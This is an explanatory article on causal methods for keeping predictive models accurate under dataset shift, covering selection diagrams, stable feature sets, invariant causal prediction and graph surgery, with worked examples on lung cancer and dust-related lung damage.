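# Graph surgery and stable feature sets: building predictors that survive specified changes in the data-generating process

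## What has to stay fixed for a prediction rule to survive a change of environment?

Graph surgery and the selection of stable feature sets are methods for building predictive models that keep working after known parts of the data-generating process change. A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past records, that uses known facts about a case (its features) to estimate an unknown one (the target). The usual method is to pool the records and choose the rule with the smallest average error on them. This works when new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, but often they don't. A model that did well in testing can become less accurate when a hospital uses it after it was trained on another hospital's patients, or when a bank keeps using it to assess credit after its customers' habits have changed.

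Machine-learning researchers call a change of environment dataset shift. An environment is any setting that produces data, such as a hospital, a country or a year. The model learns from records collected in the training environment and is used in the deployment environment. To build a predictor that survives the shift, the modeller draws the process behind the data as a causal graph, marks the steps that may differ between environments, and looks for a prediction rule that does not depend on the marked steps.

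Most of the examples come from medicine. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, trace the problem back to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which then failed on outside data. They describe a similar pattern today, in which a model works well at its original hospital and much less well at the next. Adding the second hospital's data to the training set restores performance there, but the model can still be nearly random at a third.

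### A model that leans on a prescribing habit

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, give the example of a hospital that wants to diagnose lung cancer from two entries in a patient's record, chest pain and aspirin use. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking raises the risk of both lung cancer and heart disease, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of the heart disease. The records don't show whether a patient smokes.

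In the training hospital, an aspirin entry is a proxy for smoking, so a model fitted to both entries will assign a higher probability of cancer to people who take aspirin. Suppose the model is then used in a second hospital, where doctors follow a different prescribing policy. Tumours still cause as much pain, and aspirin still relieves it as well. But an aspirin entry is a stronger or weaker sign of smoking than it was in the training hospital, so the model misjudges the cancer risk of patients who have one.

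This example is hypothetical. Lasko and colleagues list site-specific practice as one of several reasons models fail at new sites, alongside overfitting, leaks of the outcome into the training data, and mismatched definitions of the variables. They know of no experiment that compared the contribution of experimenters' mistakes with that of real differences between sites. The evidence that models pick up traces of what doctors do is firmer. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2022), in *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms*, cite a model of three-year mortality trained on one hospital's records. For 68% of the laboratory tests, the timing of the order predicted death better than the test result did. Order times depend on hospital policy and individual doctors' preferences, so there is little reason to expect that association to hold elsewhere.

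### Causal graphs and mechanisms

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. Write K for smoking, T for lung cancer (the target), A for aspirin and C for chest pain. The example has four arrows:

K → T, K → A, T → C, A → C

The missing arrows matter as much as the ones drawn. Leaving out an arrow from K to C means assuming that smoking affects chest pain only through cancer and aspirin. A cardiologist might object that smoking can also cause chest pain through heart disease. The example omits that path, but drawing the graph makes such objections easy to raise.

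The process that produces one variable from its direct causes is that variable's mechanism. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, write it as a function that takes the direct causes, plus outside influences that the graph leaves out, and returns the variable's value. They assume that the function stays as it is unless somebody explicitly intervenes on it. In data, a mechanism shows up as a conditional distribution, P(V | parents of V), where the parents are the variables with arrows into V. Multiplying the mechanisms together gives the joint distribution of everything in the graph:

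P(K, T, A, C) = P(K) · P(T | K) · P(A | K) · P(C | T, A)

We can factor the same joint distribution in many other ways, such as by starting with P(C) and working backwards. The causal order is special because each factor describes a separate process in the world, so one factor can change while the rest stay fixed. For example, a hospital committee can change P(A | K) without affecting how tumours cause pain. A mechanism shift is an arbitrary change in one mechanism between environments that leaves the others unchanged.

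Only one of the four factors differs between the two hospitals. The quantity that the model estimates, P(T | A, C), differs all the same. To get it from the product, sum over the unrecorded smoking status and rescale so that the probabilities of cancer and no cancer add up to one (the sign ∝ stands for that rescaling):

P(T | A, C) ∝ P(C | T, A) · Σₖ P(k) · P(T | k) · P(A | k)

The prescribing policy P(A | k) multiplies P(T | k) inside the sum, so rescaling cannot remove it. Suppose one hospital gives aspirin only to smokers. Every patient with an aspirin entry is then a smoker, and the sum reduces to the smokers' risk of cancer. Suppose another hospital gives aspirin to smokers and non-smokers at the same rate. Then P(A | k) is the same for every k, so it drops out, and the aspirin entry gives no information about smoking. Two patients with identical records, one from each hospital, therefore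 have different probabilities of cancer, and both probabilities are correct. More data from the first hospital would not help at the second, because even with unlimited records the model would only learn the rule that is correct for the first.

If the hospitals had recorded smoking, the problem would go away. The formula would become P(T | K, A, C) ∝ P(T | K) · P(C | T, A), because P(A | K) does not depend on T and so cancels. The damage therefore comes from a changing mechanism combined with an unrecorded common cause.

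A two-headed arrow, or bidirected edge, represents a hidden common cause of the two variables at its ends. If K is hidden, the aspirin graph becomes T ↔ A, T → C and A → C. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out in the 2022 paper that a modeller can draw such an edge without knowing what the hidden cause is. Leaving the edge out is the stronger claim, because it means that the two variables share no hidden cause.

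### Reading independence off the graph

Redoing the algebra for every set of features would be tedious, and impractical with dozens of variables. A graphical rule called d-separation determines from the arrows alone which variables must be independent of each other once the values of certain others are known. Applying the rule involves checking how the arrows meet at each intermediate variable on every path between two variables, where a path can follow arrows in either direction.

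In a chain such as K → T → C, smoking affects chest pain through cancer, so once cancer status is known, smoking provides no further information about chest pain along this path. In a fork such as T ← K → A, cancer and aspirin are associated because smoking causes both, and the association disappears among people with the same smoking status.

In a collider, T → C ← A, by contrast, the two causes are not associated through their common effect until we learn something about that effect. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with two independent coins. If we learn that at least one landed tails, the coins become dependent, because heads on one now implies tails on the other. Learning about a variable further downstream of the collider has a similar effect, because it gives us indirect information about the collider.

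A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider that is outside Z and has no descendant in Z. If Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given Z in every distribution that fits the graph. If Z leaves a path open, the variables may be dependent given Z, but in some such distributions they are still independent.

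### Marking what may change

A causal graph describes a single environment. Pearl and Bareinboim (2011), in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, extended the graph to cover several, so they could work out when the result of an experiment in one population holds in another, for instance whether a treatment effect measured in Los Angeles applies in New York. They add square nodes called selection variables, each pointing at a variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations. The resulting graph is called a selection diagram. The notation is still used, for example in *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026).

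A selection variable is an odd sort of node. *Variable selection for transportability* (2019) describes it as an indicator that points to part of the data-generating model, and not as a standard random variable. Moving from one hospital to another corresponds to switching its value, but nobody needs a probability for "being in hospital 2". In the aspirin example there is one such marker, S → A, because the prescribing policy P(A | K) is the only mechanism that the modeller expects to vary:

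S → A, K → T, K → A, T → C, A → C (K unrecorded)

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria adopted this notation for prediction. In their version, a selection variable means that the mechanism it marks may vary arbitrarily, and the diagram covers a family of environments, including ones without data. The variables that selection variables point to are called mutable, and here aspirin is the only one. Their later work also lets a modeller mark a single arrow, which they call an unstable edge.

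Drawing a marker on a variable assumes little, because the marker means only that the variable's mechanism might differ between environments. Omitting one is a stronger assumption. For example, leaving chest pain unmarked assumes that cancer and aspirin affect pain in the same way at every hospital where the model will be used. Pearl and Bareinboim describe the limiting case, in which every variable has a marker. The modeller then has no reason to rely on any mechanism being shared, and nothing learned in one environment applies to another.

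That case could arise in practice. Lasko and colleagues argue that sites differ so much in how staff measure things, which tests they order and when they order them that it is hard to see how any recorded clinical variable could be stable. If they are right about a particular hospital database, an accurate diagram of it would have markers nearly everywhere. The method works only if the sites share some part of the process, and clinicians would have to judge whether they do.

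Data alone cannot always settle where the markers go, as an example from Pearl and Bareinboim shows. Suppose that people in New York and Los Angeles differ in their language skills. These skills don't affect how anyone responds to treatment, but they vary with age, which does. If the skills differ because New Yorkers are older, the treatment effect measured in Los Angeles needs an adjustment. If the two cities have the same ages and New Yorkers simply pick up the skills earlier, the Los Angeles result applies as it stands. When neither study recorded age, the available data fit both explanations equally well, so choosing between them requires other knowledge about the two cities.

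### Stability

With the markers in place there is an exact answer to the question of what has to stay fixed. A predictor that uses the features Z is stable if the target is independent of every selection variable given Z:

P(T | Z, S) = P(T | Z)

When P(T | Z) is the same in every environment, it is a stable distribution and Z is a stable feature set. A model fitted in one environment then estimates the right quantity for all the others, even if the frequencies of the features change. Z is a stable feature set if it d-separates the markers from the target, meaning that it blocks every path between them.

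The aspirin diagram has two such paths: S → A ← K → T, with a collider at aspirin, and S → A → C ← T, with a collider at chest pain. Both are blocked when the model uses no features. Using aspirin alone opens the first path. Using chest pain alone opens both, because chest pain is the collider on the second path and lies downstream of the collider on the first. Using both features still leaves the first path open. As Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria observe, the only stable feature set is the empty one, which means giving every patient the same overall probability of cancer.

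Dropping the mutable variable does work in other diagrams. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) discusses a hypothetical model that predicts whether a patient's dementia will be severe in two years. Its features are a blood biomarker and a prescription for donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. Some clinics prescribe the drug only to patients with advanced symptoms, others at the first signs. A model trained in the first kind of clinic treats the prescription as a sign of imminent decline, so it raises false alarms in the second kind. Unobserved neurodegeneration causes the outcome, the prescription and the biomarker, and the biomarker also influences the prescription. Since the drug has no effect on the biomarker in this graph, the biomarker alone is a stable and useful feature set. The policies differ in much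 the same way in the aspirin example, but dropping the drug fails there because aspirin affects chest pain.

### Two familiar shifts, and a lookalike

Much of the machine-learning literature classifies dataset shifts by which part of the distribution has changed. Two of the standard categories can be represented by selection diagrams with a single marker. Let X be all the features.

S → X → T

In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, say from younger patients to older ones, while the way the features X produce the target T stays the same. Conditioning on X blocks the chain from the environment through X to T, so P(T | X) is stable.

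S → T → X

Under label shift, for example, a disease becomes more or less common while its symptoms in those who have it stay the same. P(X | T) is stable, but P(T | X) is not, because by Bayes' rule P(T | X) ∝ P(X | T) · P(T), and P(T) has changed. A cough is better evidence of influenza in January than in July. No choice of features will help, because the marker points directly at the target, with nothing in between to condition on. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria note that no stable feature set exists whenever the target itself is mutable.

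P(T | X) is stable in the covariate-shift diagram S → X → T, but adding a hidden common cause of X and T (X ↔ T) makes it unstable. The marker S still points only at the features X, but X is now a collider on the path S → X ↔ T, so conditioning on X opens that path. You can't distinguish the two cases by comparing only the features at two hospitals, because the feature distribution differs in both.

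Butler and colleagues open their article with a fictional case of this sort of confusion. A sepsis model fails at a second hospital, and investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently there. They apply the standard correction, reweighting the training data, but performance hardly improves. The model failed because the hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which produces different readings for the same patient. The remedy would have been to calibrate the measurements.

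### Acting before or after the data arrive

Reweighting is one of many methods that adjust a model using data from the deployment environment, often without labels. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria call these methods reactive. When such data are available, reactive methods can keep information that a stable model has to discard. In the dementia example, a developer who knows the new clinic's prescribing pattern could leave donepezil in the model and reweight for it. But adaptation takes time and computing power and must be repeated at each site, and Butler and colleagues add that privacy rules may forbid retraining on new patients. Adaptation is also impossible when the developer does not yet know where the model will be deployed.

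Proactive methods act before deployment and use no data from the new environment, so they need another source of information about what might change. In their 2022 paper, Subbaswamy and colleagues divide these methods by that source. In one group, the user specifies the shifts. For a model that reads chest X-rays, these might be changes in the make of scanner, the orientation of the image and the colour encoding. The method then returns a predictor that is stable under exactly those changes, provided that one exists and the user's description of the data-generating process is right. The other group uses datasets collected in several environments and keeps the relationships that hold across all of them. The user doesn't have to draw a graph of the process, but the datasets must vary enough to show the shifts that matter. The resulting guarantee covers new hospitals that resemble a mixture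 of the training hospitals, but it doesn't directly establish what a buyer is likely to want to know, such as whether the model will work with a new scanner.

The groups overlap. One method that Subbaswamy and colleagues mention infers candidate shifts from several datasets, then lets the user choose which ones to guard against. Researchers have looked for stable feature sets both by reading them off a graph and by testing them across datasets. Graph surgery, in its original form, relies on declared shifts. It can learn from a single environment, but it needs the graph and the markers in advance.

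## Which sets of features give the same prediction rule everywhere?

A modeller who has drawn a selection diagram can find the stable feature sets by searching for them:

1. List every subset of the recorded features, including the empty one.
2. Discard each subset that fails to d-separate the target from the selection variables.
3. For each remaining subset, fit a model to the training data using only those features.
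4. Keep the model with the lowest validation loss, meaning the lowest error on records from the training environment that the modeller held back from the fitting.

Subbaswamy and colleagues call this approach graph pruning in their 2019 paper. The first two steps require only the diagram. The third is ordinary supervised learning, because any regression or classification method can estimate P(target | Z) from the recorded data.

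### Eight subsets, two survivors

Take a made-up example with three features. A health service wants to estimate the lung damage, Y, of people in a town where many jobs are dusty. It records the years each person has worked in dust (W), the result of a breathing test (M) and the days of sick leave the person took (L). Dust damages the lungs, and damage leads to worse test results and more sick leave. Towns differ in how much dusty work there is and in how generous the sick-leave rules are, so W and L are mutable and each has a marker:

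S₁ → W → Y → M

S₂ → L ← Y

Only two paths connect a marker to the target. The chain S₁ → W → Y is open unless the model uses W. The path S₂ → L ← Y is blocked unless the model uses L, because L is a collider. A stable set must therefore include W and exclude L. The breathing test M lies on neither path, so it is optional, and the stable sets are {W} and {W, M}.

To see how much instability increases prediction error, suppose W has mean 0 and variance 1 in the training town. Y equals W plus random noise, and M and L each equal Y plus noise. Each noise term has variance 1. In the deployment town, W is 2 units higher on average, and generous rules add 4 units to L at any given level of lung damage. The table gives the average squared error of the best rule for each subset, fitted in the training town.

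| Features used | Open path from a marker | Error in training town | Error in deployment town |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | S₁ → W → Y | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| W | none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| M | S₁ → W → Y | 0.67 | 1.11 |
| L | both paths | 0.67 | 4.67 |
| W, M | none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| W, L | S₂ → L ← Y | 0.50 | 4.50 |
| M, L | both paths | 0.40 | 1.84 |
| W, M, L | S₂ → L ← Y | 0.33 | 2.11 |

Ordinary training would choose all three features because they give the lowest error in the training town, but in the deployment town their error is about four times that of {W, M}. Choosing the stable subset with the lowest validation loss gives {W, M}.

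An unstable set can still predict well under some shifts. In this deployment town, the breathing test alone does almost as well as W alone. The model with all three features would still have a lower error than the model with {W, M} if the sick-leave rules added less than about 1.2 units to L. But a marker allows arbitrarily large changes. If W were 10 units higher instead of 2, the breathing-test model would have an error of about 11.8, while the model that uses W would still have an error of 1.

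Bayes' rule shows why the paths matter:

P(Y | W, M, L) ∝ P(Y | W) · P(M | Y) · P(L | Y)

The last factor depends on the sick-leave rules, and leaving L out of the model removes it. The distribution of W cancels in the rescaling, as the prescribing policy did when smoking was recorded. It comes back if the model leaves out W:

P(Y | M) ∝ P(M | Y) · Σ_w P(w) · P(Y | w)

The rule now depends on P(w), the amount of dusty work in the town. The breathing test works the same way everywhere, but a given result should raise more concern in a town where more people have damaged lungs.

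### Why the causes are safe and often weak

The direct causes of the target form a stable set if the modeller has recorded all of them, no marker points at the target, and the target shares no hidden common cause with the features. Any path from a marker to the target then reaches the target through one of its causes or one of its effects. If it arrives through a cause, the last arrow points from that cause to the target, so the cause is the middle of a chain or a fork, and conditioning on it blocks the path. If it arrives through an effect, the arrows at both ends of the path point inward, so the path must contain a collider. The collider nearest the target is downstream of it, so neither that collider nor anything it influences can be one of the target's causes, and conditioning on the causes leaves the path blocked.

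This guarantee is strong because it holds wherever else the markers are, so the modeller does not need to know which of the other mechanisms will change. But causes can be poor predictors. In the example, years of dusty work leave half of the variation in lung damage unexplained. In medicine, the causes of a disease are often weak evidence of whether a particular person has it today, and a symptom is frequently better evidence.

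Adding the breathing test cuts the error of the model that uses W alone from 1.00 to 0.50, because the test is a second source of information about the same damage. The test is safe to use because damage affects its result in the same way in every town. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give a skin cancer example with two causes and two symptoms, one of which looks different in populations with different skin tones. The best stable set is the causes plus the other symptom if that symptom does not change between populations, and the causes alone if it does. A modeller who isn't sure whether it changes must either use only the causes, which is the cautious choice, or find out more.

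A few labelled cases from the deployment environment could be enough to choose among the candidates. Kostin and colleagues prove that, in linear regression, the number needed depends on how much the candidates differ in accuracy. If the errors of two candidates differ by Δ, no method can reliably pick the better one with far fewer than 1/Δ labelled cases. When the candidates are close, knowing the causal structure helps little, but choosing the wrong one also adds little error.

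### The stable blanket

When the graph is known and there are no hidden common causes, the best stable set can be constructed from the graph. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019) call it the stable blanket in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*. The construction first removes every effect of the target whose own mechanism may change, along with everything downstream of those effects. The stable blanket then consists of the target's direct causes, its remaining direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. In the lung example this is {W, M}. If the service also recorded lost wages, which depend on sick leave, the construction would remove them too, because they are indirect evidence about sick leave.

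The other causes of an effect are useful because they help interpret it. Suppose age also lowers the breathing-test result. A poor result is then stronger evidence of dust damage in a young person than in an old one, so age belongs in the model even though it does not affect dust damage in this graph.

Pfister and colleagues place the stable blanket between the Markov blanket and the target's direct causes. The Markov blanket is the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant for predicting the target in a single environment. It consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. If no mechanism changes, the stable blanket equals the Markov blanket. If every mechanism except the target's may change, the stable blanket shrinks to the direct causes. Assuming that no marker points at the target, Pfister and colleagues prove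 that the stable blanket has the lowest mean squared error among all feature sets whose regression stays the same across environments.

Step 4 of the search needs care when there is more than one good candidate. If one stable set contains another, the larger one is at least as accurate in every environment, given enough data to fit it. If neither contains the other, the one that is more accurate in training may be less accurate in deployment. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) therefore compares the stable subsets by a minimax analysis. Stability alone does not guarantee that a set is the best choice in the worst case.

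### The cost of the search

A set of d features has 2^d subsets, which is about a thousand for ten features and about a million for twenty. Checking d-separation is fast, but fitting and testing a model for each subset is slow, and Pfister and colleagues put the limit of an exhaustive search at about 15 variables.

If the graph has no hidden common causes, the modeller doesn't need to search for the largest stable set. As Kostin and colleagues note, it is everything that remains after the crossing-out step above, so the modeller can read it off the graph and let the fitting procedure ignore the irrelevant features. With hidden common causes, there may be many stable sets that cannot be enlarged without losing stability. With d features there can be as many as 2^(d/4) of them, or about a thousand for 40 features.

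One difficulty is that stability is a property of feature sets, not of individual features. Suppose that a feature A has a changing mechanism, the target causes a feature B, and a hidden variable affects both A and B. Then {A} and {B} are each stable, but {A, B} is not, because conditioning on both features opens the path from the marker through A, the hidden variable and B to the target. A search that adds individually stable features one by one can therefore produce an unstable set unless it checks the whole set after each addition.

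When the search is unavoidable, the modeller can shorten it by limiting the size of the sets. With 100 features and at most three in a set, a fast test can feasibly check all 166,751 subsets. The modeller can also screen the features first, using a method such as the Lasso, a regression that sets the coefficients of unhelpful features to zero. Pfister and colleagues sample subsets at random after screening, and in their experience about 1,000 were often enough. Each shortcut can miss the best set, and screening can discard a cause that happens to be a weak predictor in the training data.

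### Several datasets in place of a graph

A modeller without a graph can instead test each feature set for stability on records from several environments. This idea is the basis of invariant causal prediction, a method for discovering causes that Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) developed in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. They reasoned that the direct causes predict the target in the same way in every environment, so a feature set whose prediction rule changes between environments cannot be the set of direct causes.

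In its linear form, the method assumes that some set of features, with fixed coefficients γ, satisfies the same equation in every environment:

Y = μ + Xγ + ε

Here μ is a constant, X stands for the features, and γ is zero for every feature outside the set. The noise ε has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of the features in the set. The distribution of the features can change in any way between environments. For each subset of features, the method tests the hypothesis that one such equation fits all the environments.

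Peters and colleagues give two versions of the test. The more exact one takes each environment in turn, fits a regression to the data from all the others, and checks whether its errors on the environment left out are larger than chance would explain. This is a Chow test, which economists use to detect changes in a regression relationship. The faster version fits a single regression to the pooled data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. Both versions correct for the number of environments. In data from gene-knockout experiments, for example, the activity of one gene varied more in the knockout samples than in the others, which ruled out the empty set. When the regression included a second gene, the difference was no longer significant, so the set containing that gene passed.

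The method then returns the features that appear in every accepted set. If the health service had data from towns that differed in both dusty work and sick-leave rules, then given enough records the tests would accept {W} and {W, M}, and the method would return {W}, the true cause.

At a 5% significance level, the probability is at least 95% that every feature in this intersection belongs to the set the method assumes to exist, such as the direct causes. This is because the intersection must lie inside that set if the test accepts it, and a valid test wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time. The guarantee holds however many subsets are tested, since it depends only on the test of that one set.

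The intersection of the accepted sets may be empty. With only one environment, no set can fail the test, so the empty set passes and the method identifies no causes. The same happens if the environments are too alike. Kostin and colleagues report that in practice the intersection is often empty or contains only a few of the causes. They suggest that the collection of accepted sets is more useful for prediction than its intersection, which omits the breathing test in the lung example.

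### From finding causes to predicting

*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) applies the same kind of test to prediction. It assumes that the target's distribution given some subset of the features is the same in all environments, and it infers a suitable subset from the training datasets. It gives examples in which the environments are diverse enough for the resulting model to outperform pooling the data, even on average. A method by Sara Magliacane and co-authors also needs no drawn graph, and uses logical constraints to work out which sets are stable.

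Wrongly accepting an unstable feature set matters more for prediction than for finding causes. If a test with little data accepts such a set, the guarantee of invariant causal prediction still holds, because an extra accepted set can only shrink the intersection of the accepted sets. But a predictive method that picks the most accurate accepted set may pick the unstable one, since unstable features are often the most predictive in the training data. With small samples, the test can miss a real difference between hospitals, so the predictive method can fail without warning.

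Stabilised regression, which Pfister and colleagues propose, reduces this risk by averaging models fitted to different subsets. It fits a model for each candidate subset, discards those that fail a stability test or predict clearly worse than the best stable subset, and gives the rest equal weight. Pfister and colleagues tested it on 1,000 simulated linear datasets in which the shifts in the test environments were up to ten times as large as in the training environments. In 542 datasets, the stable blanket and the Markov blanket were the same, and nearly all the methods performed about equally well. In the other 458, stabilised regression predicted better than ordinary regression and the other methods they compared.

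Ordinary regression can also approach the stable rule if the training environments differ enough. Pfister and colleagues work through a case that matches the lung example with W and L as the only features. If the shift in L has variance v across the training environments, pooled regression gives L a coefficient of 1/(2 + v). The coefficient is 0.5 when the towns have the same sick-leave rules (v = 0) and 0.1 when v is 8. As v grows, it approaches zero, its value in the stable rule. Testing for stability therefore helps most when the deployment environment will differ more than the training environments did.

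### What the datasets must show

Instead of using a graph, these methods assume that the target's mechanism is the same in all environments and that the training environments show the shifts that matter. The second assumption is needed because a test cannot detect a shift that does not appear in those environments.

If the health service has data from several towns with different amounts of dusty work but the same sick-leave rules, all four subsets that contain W pass the test, including the full set of three features. The full set is the most accurate, so a predictive method would choose it, and its error would rise from 0.33 to 2.11 in the deployment town of the table. Invariant causal prediction would still return {W}. If only the sick-leave rules differ, every set without L passes, including the empty set, and invariant causal prediction returns the empty set.

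Peters and colleagues work out which interventions are enough to identify all the target's causes in linear models. A separate intervention on every variable other than the target is sufficient, and for some graphs a single intervention on the right cause is enough. The modeller need not know which variables changed. The modeller can also create environments by splitting one dataset, say by year of birth, provided that the target does not influence the splitting variable. When illness is the target, splitting patients by a consequence of their illness would break the guarantee.

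Much of the recent work keeps this scheme but changes how it scores the subsets. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes the two main options of using the most predictive subset that passes the test or averaging over several good ones. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) infers from the data which features are invariant, but still assumes that at least one invariant set exists. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) replaces the test with a score that combines the average loss across environments with its variance. However, equal losses are weaker evidence than equal prediction rules. If towns differ only in their sick-leave rules, separate models fitted to W and L in each town will be equally accurate, even though each town needs a different model.

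Some shortcuts miss more of the stable sets. *MOTIF* (2026), a method for predicting the properties of materials, uses a language model to sort the materials into groups, which it treats as environments. It applies a Chow test to each feature separately, discards those that fail, and builds a set from the rest. In the lung example this would discard the breathing test, which is unstable alone but stable alongside W. The method keeps a feature when its p-value is above 0.01. This threshold is lenient, though the paper calls it strict, because it discards only the features with strong evidence of instability.

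Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, question whether the modeller should look for one fixed set. When a cause of the target is missing from the records, a feature that isn't a cause can stand in for it, which improves predictions where its link to that cause holds and harms them where the link has changed. Their method uses the unlabelled features of each new environment to guess the kind of shift, then chooses the feature set accordingly. In simulations and two applications, it predicted better than any of the fixed choices they compared it with. Unlike the search with a graph and invariant causal prediction, it needs unlabelled data from the deployment environment.

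### When there is nothing useful to find

In the aspirin example, the only stable set is the empty one, which a search using the graph finds immediately. In their 2019 paper, Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated the case to see how a search using datasets would behave. They generated ten training environments that differed in how strongly smoking influenced aspirin use, and ran the method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues on them. The resulting model ignored every feature, so its error stayed the same however much the prescribing policy changed. Ordinary regression was more accurate when the policy was close to those in the training data, and much less accurate when it was far from them.

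As under label shift, no set is stable when the target's own mechanism changes. Suppose some towns introduce better dust masks, so that ten years of dusty work do less damage there. A marker now points directly at Y, and even the model that uses only the true cause is wrong. If the training towns differ in their masks, the tests will reject every subset, given enough data, so the modeller will learn of the problem before deployment. If they all use the same masks, the usual sets will pass and the problem will appear only after deployment. In a second simulation by Subbaswamy and colleagues, the mechanism of the target varied between environments. The method again fell back on the overall average, but this time its error grew quickly as the deployment environment became less like the training ones.

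Both diagrams still contain mechanisms that do not change. Cancer and aspirin affect chest pain in the same way at every hospital, and lung damage affects the breathing test in the same way whatever masks people wear. Feature selection cannot make use of these stable mechanisms, because a model that conditions on chest pain or the test result also picks up the associations that pass through the changing mechanism. Subbaswamy and colleagues (2022) call conditioning a coarse tool because blocking one unstable link often means discarding many stable ones.

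## What can be done when no useful feature set is stable?

Subbaswamy and colleagues devised graph surgery in their 2019 paper to use the stable mechanisms that feature selection has to leave out, such as the effect of cancer and aspirin on chest pain. The modeller writes the joint distribution as a product of mechanisms, deletes the factors for the mutable variables, and predicts from what is left.

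In the aspirin graph, deleting the prescribing policy P(A | K) from the product and summing over the unrecorded smoking status K leaves P(T) · P(C | T, A), which the modeller then rescales:

P(T | C, do(A)) ∝ P(T) · P(C | T, A)

The notation do(A) means that somebody sets the value of A from outside instead of leaving it to the usual process. On the graph, this erases every arrow into A, including the one from the marker, which gives the method its name. The distribution that would hold if A were set this way is called an interventional distribution. The modeller calculates it from ordinary records, without changing any patient's treatment, and sets A to the value in each patient's record.

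### The aspirin example in numbers

Suppose half of all patients smoke, and 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have lung cancer, so 12.5% of all patients have it. The training hospital gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, and the deployment hospital does the reverse. Among patients with cancer, 80% of those not given aspirin have chest pain, compared with 40% of those given it. Among patients without cancer, the rates are 20% and 10%.

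Consider a patient who takes aspirin and has chest pain. At the training hospital, 17% of aspirin takers have cancer, so the ordinary rule gives

0.17 × 0.4 / (0.17 × 0.4 + 0.83 × 0.1) = 45%

At the deployment hospital, most aspirin takers are non-smokers and only 8% have cancer, so the correct figure is 26%. Surgery uses the overall rate of 12.5% in place of either number:

0.125 × 0.4 / (0.125 × 0.4 + 0.875 × 0.1) = 36%

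| Aspirin | Chest pain | Ordinary rule learned in training | Correct value at deployment | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 45% | 26% | 36% |
| no | yes | 26% | 45% | 36% |
| yes | no | 12% | 5% | 9% |
| no | no | 2% | 5% | 3% |

The 36% is wrong at both hospitals because surgery ignores the information about smoking in a patient's aspirin entry. It is the share of patients with aspirin and chest pain who would have cancer if a hospital handed out aspirin by lottery. It would also be correct at any hospital that prescribes aspirin to smokers and non-smokers at the same rate.

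Surgery still uses the aspirin entry in another way, because aspirin can mask the pain that a tumour would otherwise cause. A patient without chest pain has a 9% probability of cancer with aspirin and 3% without it. Among patients with pain, the entry does not change the probability of cancer, but only because aspirin in this example halves the probability of pain whether or not the patient has cancer.

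At the deployment hospital, the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the predicted and correct probabilities is about 10 percentage points for the ordinary rule and 5 for surgery. The stable feature set only allows predicting the overall rate of 12.5% for everyone, which gives a gap of 15 points, so here the stable model is worse than the unstable ordinary rule. At the training hospital, the ordinary rule is exact and surgery is off by about 5 points.

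### The procedure

With a larger graph, the modeller needs a systematic procedure for deciding which features to keep and whether the records are sufficient.

1. Replace the hidden variables in the selection diagram with arrows and bidirected edges between the recorded ones.
2. List the mutable variables M.
3. For each subset Z of the other recorded features, form the distribution P(T | Z, do(M)).
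4. Rewrite it as a distribution with nothing to the right of the bar except interventions.
5. Check whether the training data determine that distribution and, if so, write it as a formula in ordinary probabilities.
6. Fit the formula to the training data and rescale it so that it sums to one over the values of the target.
7. Among all the rules obtained this way, keep the one with the lowest validation loss.

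The first step can change which variables are mutable. If the share of smokers also differs between hospitals, the drawing has a marker pointing at smoking (K), which nobody recorded. Removing K passes its marker on to the variables that smoking affects, cancer and aspirin, so both become mutable.

Any distribution from step 3 is stable because the markers connect to the rest of the graph only through their arrows into M. Once the modeller erases those arrows, nothing links the environment to the target. The search covers many subsets Z because the training data may determine a distribution that uses some of the features even when they don't determine the one that uses all of them.

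Step 4 uses the definition of conditional probability. P(T | C, do(A)) equals P(T, C | do(A)) divided by a quantity that does not depend on T, so the modeller can work with the joint distribution and leave the division to step 6. Before using the joint distribution, the procedure moves features from Z into the intervention wherever observing a feature and setting it have the same consequences for the target. The modeller can check this on the graph with one of the rules of Pearl's do-calculus.

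### When the records determine the answer

P(T, C | do(A)) describes a hospital that may not exist, so the records of a real hospital may not determine it. The distribution is identifiable if those records and the causal graph together determine it. Step 5 uses the ID algorithm, which Jin Tian, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl developed between 2002 and 2006 to decide, for any causal graph, whether such a distribution is identifiable.

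The algorithm groups recorded variables that are connected by a chain of bidirected edges. The joint distribution is then a product with one term per group, and every term can be computed from the recorded data. To intervene on a variable, the algorithm removes it from its group's term. It removes variables one at a time, and it can remove a variable as long as that variable doesn't directly cause any other variable in its group.

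In the aspirin graph (T ↔ A, T → C, A → C), the groups are {T, A}, with the term P(T, A), and {C}, with the term P(C | T, A). Aspirin's only direct effect is chest pain, which is in the other group, so the algorithm can sum P(T, A) over aspirin's values. This leaves P(T) and gives the surgery rule.

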